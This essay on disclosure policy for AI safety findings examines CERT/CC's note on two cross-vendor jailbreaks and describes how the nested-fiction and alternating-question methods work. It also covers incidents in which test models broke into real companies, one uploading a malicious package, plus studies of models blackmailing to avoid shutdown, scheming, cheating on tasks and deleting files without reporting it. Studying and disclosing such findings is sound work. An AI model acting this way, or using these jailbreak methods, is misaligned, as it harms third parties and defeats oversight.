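Schneier's argument that companies fix what embarrasses them also works less well for jailbreaks. A company has to repair a software hole to end the embarrassment, but it can block the jailbreak examples in the newspaper without fixing the weakness behind them. Kolter's fresh strings were a good way to test whether the companies had fixed anything beyond the published cases. Anyone who publishes a transferable attack could do the same by keeping some examples unpublished and running them a few months later.

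A developer may not respond even to a public description of a flaw. In July 2026 a researcher and colleagues from CERT/CC's parent institute described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. In December he complained that a jailbreak still worked and that the company wasn't answering his emails, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). This is only his account, but if it's accurate, publication at least let customers learn of a risk they wouldn't have known about from a private report.

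Criminals clearly want jailbreaks. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. This undercuts the 2023 assumption that a jailbroken chatbot mostly produces rude text. It is weaker evidence against publishing jailbreak research, because a hacker who can sell such a tool can probably find or buy a jailbreak anyway.

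I think publishing the early papers was right on balance, given what models could do at the time. But two of the papers' arguments for publishing, that the harm was small and that plenty of other jailbreaks were available, have weakened as models have become more capable and harder to break. Someone who publishes one of the few jailbreaks that still work on a strong model helps attackers much more than Zou and colleagues did.

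### Ways to publish less

The simplest compromise is CERT/CC's limited disclosure, which for a jailbreak means publishing a general description without the prompts. How much this protects depends on how hard the attack is to recreate from the description. Many-shot jailbreaking is simple enough that one sentence gives most of it away. Nobody could guess the strings in Zou and colleagues' attack from a description, but anyone with the code could generate them. To withhold something useful, a finder therefore has to work out which part an attacker would struggle to recreate, and that is often the software rather than the examples.

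In *ADVERSA* (2026), the independent researcher Harry Owiredu-Ashley tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with a model he had trained to write attacks. He named the kinds of pretext that worked, such as academic research, but withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. Yet he lists the attack-writing model among the tools the project releases, and someone who has that model has much less need of his prompts.

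A restricted archive keeps the full evidence available to people who can use it. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 patterns of risky behaviour, with tests on models from DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The public version contains the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts, and replaces sensitive details in the models' output with placeholders. Schwarz contacted the affected providers and offers them the unedited transcripts so they can reproduce the problems and check their fixes. Peer reviewers can see the same material in confidence.

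Giving the affected developer everything, and the public enough to understand the claim, suits a dispute between rival labs quite well. But independent researchers working on defences lose out. Schwarz doesn't automatically give them access, and Owiredu-Ashley asks them to write to him. In both cases one person decides who is trustworthy, which is workable for a small study but not for a jailbreak that affects the whole industry. A coordinator could hold the archive instead.

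Schwarz also offers reviewers and providers a cryptographic commitment, which lets them confirm later that nobody has altered the archive. In a common version, the finder calculates

c = H(r, m)

where m is the withheld material, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The finder hands out c and keeps r and m secret. An auditor who later receives r and m can repeat the calculation, and even a one-character change to the archive would give a different result. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short prompt and checking their guess against c.

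If a lab published the commitment c on the day it reported a jailbreak to a competitor, it could later prove that it had the evidence by then. That would help if the competitor accused the lab of inventing the finding to spoil a product launch. The commitment would not prove that the jailbreak works, so someone would still have to run it to check.

### When the technique is already known

Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three developers before publishing. He reasoned that the pretexts were widely known and that he had found no new technical vulnerability.

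This has some merit. Developers presumably receive many reports of familiar tricks, and another saying that academic pretexts sometimes work would waste their time. His evidence was also thin. He ran 15 conversations, one for each combination of five harmful aims and three models, and four ended in a jailbreak. As he points out, one conversation per combination can't establish a stable weakness in any model.

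Still, novelty seems like the wrong test for whether to report a jailbreak, because a developer may know that a trick exists without knowing that it works on the model it is currently selling. In three of the four successful conversations, the model complied fully on the first attempt, and all three AI judges gave its answer the highest possible compliance score. That is worth an email, even if the developer can't reproduce the result. 0DIN's tests are a larger example, since every jailbreak it ran against Fable 5 came from its existing catalogue and at least 11 still worked.

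His two decisions are also hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help an attacker enough to justify withholding it, it would presumably help the developer too. Anthropic drew a more sensible conclusion in 2024. It knew shorter versions of many-shot jailbreaking had appeared before, and it treated the likelihood of rediscovery as a reason to publish, but briefed its competitors first.

A better threshold would be whether the attack works repeatedly on a current model and whether the output could do serious harm. Under that rule, a finder would report a familiar trick that produces working malware but could ignore one that produces a rude poem. Novelty would still affect how long to wait before publishing, because keeping a well-known technique secret has little benefit.

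### Pliny the Liberator's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for posting jailbreaks publicly, said he had a universal jailbreak but would not release it, because he feared more model bans.

The fear was understandable because the US government had restricted Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions only on 30 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. The government had also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When that model became public in July, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy.

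Pliny's reason for withholding differs from the usual one, which is that attackers could use the jailbreak. In Rescorla's terms, the harm from publication had grown to include the government's reaction, and ordinary users would bear much of that harm. But this is a reason to keep a jailbreak from the public, not from the developer. Given how many universal jailbreaks Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, an attacker might well find the same one while the developer still doesn't know about it.

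Withholding also makes the claim very hard to assess. In June, Pliny said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the examples he posted did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. In July, outsiders had even less evidence because they had no examples. A private report to the developer would let someone test such a claim, and a published commitment would let the finder prove later what the report contained.

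Keeping a jailbreak quiet to avoid a ban leaves the public exposed if the jailbreak is dangerous enough that a well-informed government would restrict the model. If it isn't that dangerous, the better remedy is for governments to judge jailbreaks more carefully, which they can't learn to do if the people who find jailbreaks stop showing them any.

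## Coordinating when one problem affects several developers

Anthropic and Microsoft contacted their competitors directly when they found jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models. A large lab can do that because it knows whom to contact, but an outside researcher often doesn't, and even a lab may not know which of its competitors share a problem. In 2025 CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks. It warned seven companies and published on a single date, but only one company gave it a statement to include. In 2026 models from four labs broke into real computer systems because of the same faulty test setup, and nobody coordinated the announcements. The labs published their explanations on four different dates over seven weeks, and much of the coverage treated one supplier's mistake as four separate failures.

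### CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks

David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which covered both in one public note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), published on 25 April 2025. In Kuzsmar's method, which he named "Inception", the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safety rules don't apply. In Liddle's, the user asks the model how it should not answer a request, then alternates between ordinary questions and illicit ones.

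CERT/CC listed eight services as vulnerable to the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second worked on all except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. It considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own but thought the number of affected services made an attack more likely.

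| Company | CERT/CC told it on | Days until publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

Telling everyone at once is one of the main reasons to use a coordinator, yet CERT/CC notified X a month after most of its competitors and gave no reason. It may have struggled to find the right contact, or learned only later that Grok had the problem. Microsoft isn't on the list of companies notified, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services. Google's researchers had also left Microsoft out of their disclosure statements in 2023.

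CERT/CC also wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. But it printed only DeepSeek's statement, which mentions no specific change, so customers couldn't tell which services were now safer.

### Why DeepSeek called it a traditional jailbreak

The example that DeepSeek received apparently showed its model revealing "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. DeepSeek investigated and concluded that the model had made both up. If no real information had leaked, the attack had only used a contrived context to get past content restrictions. DeepSeek therefore called it a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its model's defences.

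DeepSeek was probably right about the leak, since models often invent system prompts and DeepSeek, unlike outsiders, could compare the output with the real one. But CERT/CC's main concern was that the jailbreaks produced help with weapons, drugs, phishing and malware. DeepSeek more or less conceded in its answer that the restrictions failed, which is enough to count as a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition.

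CERT/CC published after seven weeks regardless of the label, but the label matters more for the fix. Calling the problem an architectural vulnerability implies that the developer has a particular thing to repair and can say when it is fixed, whereas calling it a jailbreak implies gradual improvement with no end date.

DeepSeek's answer also made the public record inconsistent. CERT/CC's text lists DeepSeek among the services affected by both jailbreaks, but the status table beneath it marks the company as "not affected" by the first and "unknown" for the second. CERT/CC also publishes a machine-readable version for security software, in a format that can list only products known to be affected or known not to be. That version therefore omits the six companies that sent no statement and lists only DeepSeek, as not affected, so anyone relying on it would conclude that there was nothing to worry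 about.

### One faulty test environment, four labs

Irregular is an Israeli firm that tests how well AI models can hack. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their models with fewer safeguards than customers get, to measure what they could do, and told the models they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Some of the made-up companies shared a name with a real one, and several models attacked the real one.

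Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed account. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It worked out that the company was real and carried on.
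- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library of Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised the target was real.

The other labs gave less detail. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had used a basic security hole to break into a website whose address matched the fictional target's name. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed that a model hacked one outside organisation. Meta did not name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin,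 2026) reported that Google's Gemini got into three companies, guessing passwords at one and using credentials from a public repository at the other two.

The dates below come mostly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts and from what Meta and Google told the press. The date Google heard comes from The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
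|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| May | Google's three incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models escaped from a different test and got into Hugging Face's systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its old test runs and stops all hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations, reaching two of the three |
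| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| End of July | Google learns of its incidents |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after The Wall Street Journal reports them |

### Who told whom in late July

Irregular told Axios that it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Constantin took this to mean that Irregular had told all four labs. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that it found the incidents itself on 24 July and told Irregular three days later. Anthropic also wrote that neither company had known about the internet connection until Anthropic's review found it.

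The two accounts are consistent if Irregular never warned Anthropic because Anthropic already knew. Irregular heard from Anthropic on Monday 27 July, presumably checked its other clients' tests for the same fault, and told OpenAI on Wednesday, also mentioning related incidents at other labs. Google heard at about the same time. Meta has given no date, but late July would fit for it too. "Late July" would then be accurate for every lab Irregular had to tell, though it leaves out who discovered the problem.

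So Anthropic was the finder of a fault that also affected its competitors, and Irregular became the coordinator by default. Going through Irregular made sense because only Irregular knew who its other clients were, and the warning reached OpenAI within two days. Anthropic published one day after OpenAI heard. By then Anthropic had stopped its tests and warned the organisations it could reach, so it had little safety reason to delay. But OpenAI could hardly have investigated its own incident overnight, and a joint announcement would have required Anthropic to wait at least another week.

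Irregular was badly placed to arrange one because it had helped cause the problem and the labs were its customers. On 7 August it described the three known cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients had been affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It later said it had already told Google by then. Irregular may well have owed its clients confidentiality, in which case it could do little more than warn them.

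The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) handled a similar problem differently in the same weeks. It had deliberately given models internet access during hacking tests, and in 19 cases the models went beyond what AISI had authorised. Two cases involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another lab's. Martin names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as one that sent phishing emails to real developers in these tests. AISI noticed on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, and both had published by the next day. AISI is a government body with no paying clients to protect, and it issued its own account, so the public heard about both labs' models at about the same time.

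### What the staggered announcements did

Constantin explains that the grouping matters because four labs each losing control of a model would be evidence about what the models can do, while one misconfigured test environment is mostly evidence about how labs manage suppliers. Readers who learned of the incidents one at a time tended towards the first interpretation. The blogger Willison (2026) introduced OpenAI's post with "And another one" and created a tag to track accidental cyberattacks. A day later, Willison began a post about Meta with "Stop me if you've heard this one before".

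The confusion lasted into September. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, reported that Gemini had escaped its testing environment and bypassed safeguards. Irregular had told The Wall Street Journal that the model had internet access by accident, so it did not need to escape. Anthropic had publicly explained the same fault seven weeks earlier.

The timing was only partly to blame. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all named Irregular in their own statements, and Martin's article connected the three cases within days. OpenAI's models really had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face, so it was easy to assume that the next few stories were about the same kind of incident.

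"Four separate failures" was also partly right, because although the connection was a single fault, each lab could have checked it before testing or monitored its models while they ran. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Google's for about two. Anthropic admitted that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The models also behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real, and a supplier's mistake doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going.

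A joint report could have explained the shared cause once and then compared which models noticed, which stopped, and how much damage each did first. Instead the public has to compare accounts of very different quality. Anthropic described each incident at length, promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of one, and was arranging an outside review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases, which may be true, but it hasn't said which Gemini model was involved.

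Meta's early disclosure also attracted scrutiny that Google avoided for a while. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter, apparently dated two days after Meta's announcement, that questioned its safeguards, its containment of models and its decision to test with reduced guardrails. Meta had admitted to one break-in, while Google had announced none of its three, so no senator could ask about them. One letter isn't much evidence, and Google was criticized for its silence when its incidents came out. The full headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) added that Google "kept it quiet for months". But a lab that expects its incident to stay secret can see that disclosing first brings questions it might avoid by waiting.

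Google stayed silent because it saw no misalignment, meaning that it didn't think the model was pursuing aims its developer hadn't intended. It called the episode "mistaken identity", and its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had acted appropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Anthropic had similarly thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it published anyway.

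Anthropic had the better policy. The model's intentions matter to the people who train it, but three companies had an intruder in their systems regardless, and other labs needed to know that this kind of test could reach real targets. Google did make sure the three companies knew, which was the most urgent part.

### What a coordinator can and can't do

A coordinator could have helped with the timing, because the labs had no date that applied to all of them. Fifty days passed between Anthropic's announcement and Google's. That overall delay wasn't unusual, since CERT/CC also took fifty days from its first notices to publication in 2025.

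If Anthropic had brought in a coordinator on 27 July, the coordinator would have asked Irregular to warn every client that day and to shut off the internet connection. The organisations whose systems the models had entered would also have needed to hear immediately, because they couldn't wait for an embargo to end before changing any stolen passwords. The labs could then have taken two or three weeks to check their records before publishing one report that explained the shared cause and gave each lab's findings.

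The coordinator couldn't have forced Irregular to hand over its client list or Google to take part. In 2025, CERT/CC couldn't get public statements from six companies, let alone make them fix anything, and it relied on those companies to say whether their services had changed. It could, however, publish their names, the dates on which it had notified them, and the fact that it had received no statement. A similar entry for Google in August 2026 would have made it much harder for the company to stay silent. This pressure has limits, since the blank entries in VU#667211 don't seem to have prompted any company to reply by the time CERT/CC last revised the note, four days after publication.

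It's also unclear whether CERT/CC would have taken the case. Its 2025 note dealt with services that millions of people use, whereas the fault at Irregular was in a private test setup. A body with a broader remit, such as the proposed clearinghouse for AI flaws, might be a better fit. A simpler remedy is to agree on disclosure terms in contracts before anything goes wrong. A lab could require its testing firm to warn all clients of a shared fault within a day or two, and agree in advance that the firm may name the lab in a joint report after a fixed period. OpenAI has said it will review how it and its outside testers notify each other of incidents and escalate them. That review would be a natural place to add such terms.

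The usual objection to coordinated disclosure is that every additional company in an embargo makes a leak more likely. This is a serious problem for jailbreaks because each recipient gets a working attack on its competitors, and an employee could pass on either method in VU#667211 in one sentence. Giving each company only the evidence about its own model wouldn't help much, because almost the same wording worked on all of them.

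Leaving companies out is also risky, because they stay exposed and may learn of the attack at the same time as people who want to use it. If the coordinator can't trust the whole group to keep the attack secret for long, a shorter embargo for all of them seems better than a long one for a few.

The objection is much weaker for the Irregular incidents. Once Irregular had closed the connection, a leak would have given attackers almost nothing to use against the labs. The dangerous details were the names of organisations with weak passwords and exposed credentials, which the other labs didn't need. Anthropic was able to explain what had happened while withholding most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. A leak would mainly have embarrassed the labs, and limiting who knew didn't prevent that. Irregular, Google and three outside companies already knew about Gemini's break-ins,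 and The Wall Street Journal still found out.

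## Testing a rival's model for blackmail, deception and misuse

The models in Irregular's tests broke into real companies, so there were victims to warn and passwords to change. But much of what labs learn about each other's models comes from invented scenarios in which the model threatens or lies to a fictional person. The lab gets transcripts and a percentage showing how often the model did so. No company can stop the behaviour by changing a setting, and an attacker can usually do little with the result.

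In June 2025 Anthropic published results of such tests on its own models and those of six other developers, with no sign that it had arranged this with them. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models by agreement. Neither case needed an embargo, but the second suggests that a developer should have a short time to check results about its model before a competitor publishes them. A finding that a model readily helps with weapons or drugs is closer to a jailbreak and needs more care.

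### Sixteen models and a fictional executive

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it reported that the model had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to prevent its own shutdown. The finding attracted a lot of attention. For its June study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models, seven of them its own.

Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that read a made-up company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace Alex later that day. The researchers varied two pressures: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between the company's plans and the goal in the model's instructions, such as serving American interests. They never told a model to blackmail anyone. No model misbehaved when both pressures were absent, but either one alone made some of them misbehave.

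These are the results with both pressures present, from 100 runs per model:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | Anthropic | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Anthropic | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 79% |
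| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 65% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 51% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

With 100 runs, chance can move a measured rate of 80% by about eight points either way, so the results don't show which of the four models at 79% and 80% blackmails most often. Small changes in wording can also change the rate. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle in this version, but a short addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

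In another scenario the model worked for a military contractor, and a competitor asked it for secret blueprints. Across the experiments, models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people, leaked information or did something similar, often after being directly ordered not to.

### What the blackmail rates measure

The researchers deliberately left the models almost no other way to protect their goals. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. This limited any misbehaviour to one act, which made it easy to count. The 96% is therefore the rate at which Opus 4 chose blackmail when it seemed to be the only alternative to failure. It doesn't measure how often a company's email assistant will threaten staff. Anthropic wrote that models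 tended to choose ethical methods when they were available, and that it knew of no such case in real use.

The artificial setting may also have made some rates too low, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in an actual office. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to judge before acting whether it was in a test, and it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real.

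The introduction and methods sections of Anthropic's paper don't mention notifying the other six developers, so it is unclear whether they saw their models' results before publication. Anthropic released its code, so they could rerun the experiments afterwards.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and with two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the underlying models, and customers of the finished products might see fewer failures.

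| What OpenAI tested | Method | How Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the developer's instructions | Users try to extract a hidden password or talk the model out of its rules | As well as o3 or slightly better |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, plus attempts to make a maths tutor give away answers | Mostly somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual accuracy | Questions about people and facts, without web access | Few false answers, but refusals as high as 70% |
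| Scheming | 13 tasks that reward deception, 100 runs each | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 among the worst |

A program graded the answers to the 60 jailbreak questions, and Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. The program often missed refusals that redirected a request instead of flatly declining it, and Claude gave more of these than OpenAI's models did. In one case, a landlord wanted wording to disguise discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful selection criteria and a reminder of what the Fair Housing Act requires, but the program marked the answer as a failure. If OpenAI had published only the scores, readers would have thought Claude was clearly weaker than o3 on this test.

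Claude was more likely than o3 to answer a harmful question when it was rephrased as a question about history.

For the scheming tests, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that breaking the promise would get a much better result. In another, it faced an impossible programming job and could falsely report that it had finished. OpenAI averaged the rate of scheming across the 13 tasks. A model that schemes every time in one task and never in the other twelve would have the same 7.7% average as a model that schemes in 7.7% of runs on every task, though a customer would need quite different precautions for each. OpenAI therefore also counted how many tasks had scheming rates below certain levels.

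Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning on than off, and o4-mini was about as bad. Overall, OpenAI saw almost no difference between the two companies' models. But o3 usually stated plainly in its reasoning when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided such language while still deceiving people. A score doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who monitors Claude by reading its reasoning.

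### What Anthropic found, and how OpenAI answered

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to cooperate with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported that they were also the most likely to comply with malicious requests, including some about terrorist attacks.

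OpenAI's post discusses Anthropic's findings, so the companies must have exchanged results before 27 August, though it's unclear how long before. OpenAI did not dispute the findings on misuse, and wrote that they broadly matched its own priorities and that GPT-5, launched in early August, was significantly better. GPT-5 was therefore already available when the public read how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse. This timing had some of the effect of an embargo, though neither company seems to have planned it as one.

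OpenAI also warned against sweeping conclusions. It knew its own models better and had barely adapted its tests for Anthropic's. It had also designed the tests to be hard, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Anthropic's tests didn't measure everyday use either, because they used simulated scenarios.

Both companies presented the exercise as a pilot. OpenAI expected shared tools to make later rounds easier, and thought independent evaluators such as the US and UK government institutes could be particularly useful for this. Anthropic has since released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to build test situations for other models, and described it on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Such a tool lets a developer run a competitor's kind of test on its own model without waiting to be invited to a joint exercise.

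### Comparisons by outsiders

A tester that doesn't sell a rival model avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated and most did not disclose it when asked.

Gray Swan, a security company, launched a broader public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores it or doing something it has no permission to do. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed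 to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
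| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These estimates are very uncertain. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it's hard to be confident that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is larger than any plausible error. Models from the same company also differ widely, as they did in the blackmail study, where Anthropic's models ranged from 10% to 96%, so a headline that names a developer is often misleading about the particular model a customer uses.

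Gray Swan also has conflicts of interest. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts, but it also sells private tests to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. OpenAI has the best scores in the tests for cheating. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on automated jailbreaks, leads the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

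This is a reason to look closely at the method, but it is only weak evidence of bias. When Gray Swan tested how well models resist hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest and one of Nvidia's was extremely weak. A company that skewed its results to please its partners would be unlikely to have published that. Apollo Research has rules that any tester could copy. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from tests of that company's models.

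### Does a tendency need an embargo?

Rescorla's argument for keeping flaws secret assumes that attackers cause the harm and that publication helps them. But when a model lies to its own user or cheats on a task, no attacker is involved. The behaviour continues during an embargo, and customers aren't warned about it.

The developer's customers can often protect themselves at once, even if the developer needs months to retrain the model. Anthropic concluded from its blackmail tests that companies should be careful about giving models access to sensitive information with little human oversight. A company can start requiring a person to approve the model's outgoing emails the day it learns of the flaw. An embargo would only delay such precautions.

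The main objection is that describing a tendency may also show people how to exploit it. Someone who read Anthropic's study could send a company's AI agent emails saying it was about to be replaced, hoping it would do something damaging. This risk seems minor, because anyone who can put text in front of an agent has more direct attacks available, but it grows as companies give agents more authority. If a scenario reliably made a widely used agent leak customer data, the lab that found it should treat it as an attack and report it privately first.

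It is harder to decide whether to publish misuse findings. When Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 would give detailed help with drug synthesis, it told people with bad intentions which product to try, even without printing any prompts. Gray Swan does this systematically by publishing the chance that one attempt gets past each model's safeguards on chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker could compare a few models in an afternoon without these figures, while a hospital or school choosing a chatbot probably couldn't. Publishing the figures seems safe when they are fairly close across models and the tester keeps the prompts private. If one model's safeguards were far weaker than the others' and its answers would help someone build a weapon, the tester should tell the developer before publishing and allow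 time to add a filter.

OpenAI was less cautious about publishing prompts. For the maths-tutor test, it printed several that had worked on at least five of seven models, and gave the most successful one in full. These prompts only got a model to reveal the answer to a homework problem. But they did so by making an excuse sound ordinary and official, which might work for more harmful requests too. The report would have lost little if OpenAI had described the prompts instead of printing them.

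### Why a developer should still see the results first

Advance notice can be much shorter than an embargo because it is only meant to catch mistakes. The August 2025 exercise contains two examples of mistakes a competitor could easily have made.

OpenAI caught the faulty grader by reading transcripts. The other problem involved the developer message, an OpenAI feature that lets a business give a model instructions that rank above the user's. GPT-4.1 did poorly on the tutor test until OpenAI put the rules in that message, and then its score rose above 0.75. A competitor that didn't know about the feature would have published the low score in good faith, though OpenAI's engineers could have corrected the mistake in one email.

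In June 2025, Anthropic could have given notice just as simply, by sending each of the other developers the transcripts and settings for that developer's model and a publication date about a week away. They could then have looked for errors and prepared an answer for their customers.

A developer given advance notice may train its model on the exact scenario tested, which would make the published result look out of date even though the model's underlying tendency remains. It may also ask for repeated delays. The tester can prevent these by fixing a publication date. Holding back some variants of the scenario, as with jailbreaks, would reveal any narrow retraining. The tester should also treat the developer's reply as suggested corrections and decide for itself which to accept.

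A week's notice gives a developer time to show that a test ran with the wrong settings, and it is better for everyone to find that out before the result is in the headlines. Some people would object that even a week is too generous, since a competitor's public relations staff will use it to prepare excuses. They may be right, but if the developer's explanation is accurate, it is useful to readers.

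### Marketing, unfair tests and selective reporting

Anthropic's blackmail study helped the company, even though it showed Anthropic's own best model tied for the highest blackmail rate. Before the study, the story was that Claude blackmails people. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, noted that Anthropic's follow-up stressed the problem was not unique to its models. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), the researchers pointed to the "consistency across models from different providers" as a sign of a fundamental risk.

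That is fair if it means most developers had the problem, but rates from 0% to 96% are not very consistent. Press coverage obscured the differences further. VentureBeat gave the range for leading models as 65% to 96%, which leaves out the five models that scored lower. Some of these may have scored lower because they were less able to spot the opportunity for blackmail, not because they were better behaved, but readers who never saw the low scores could not consider that possibility.

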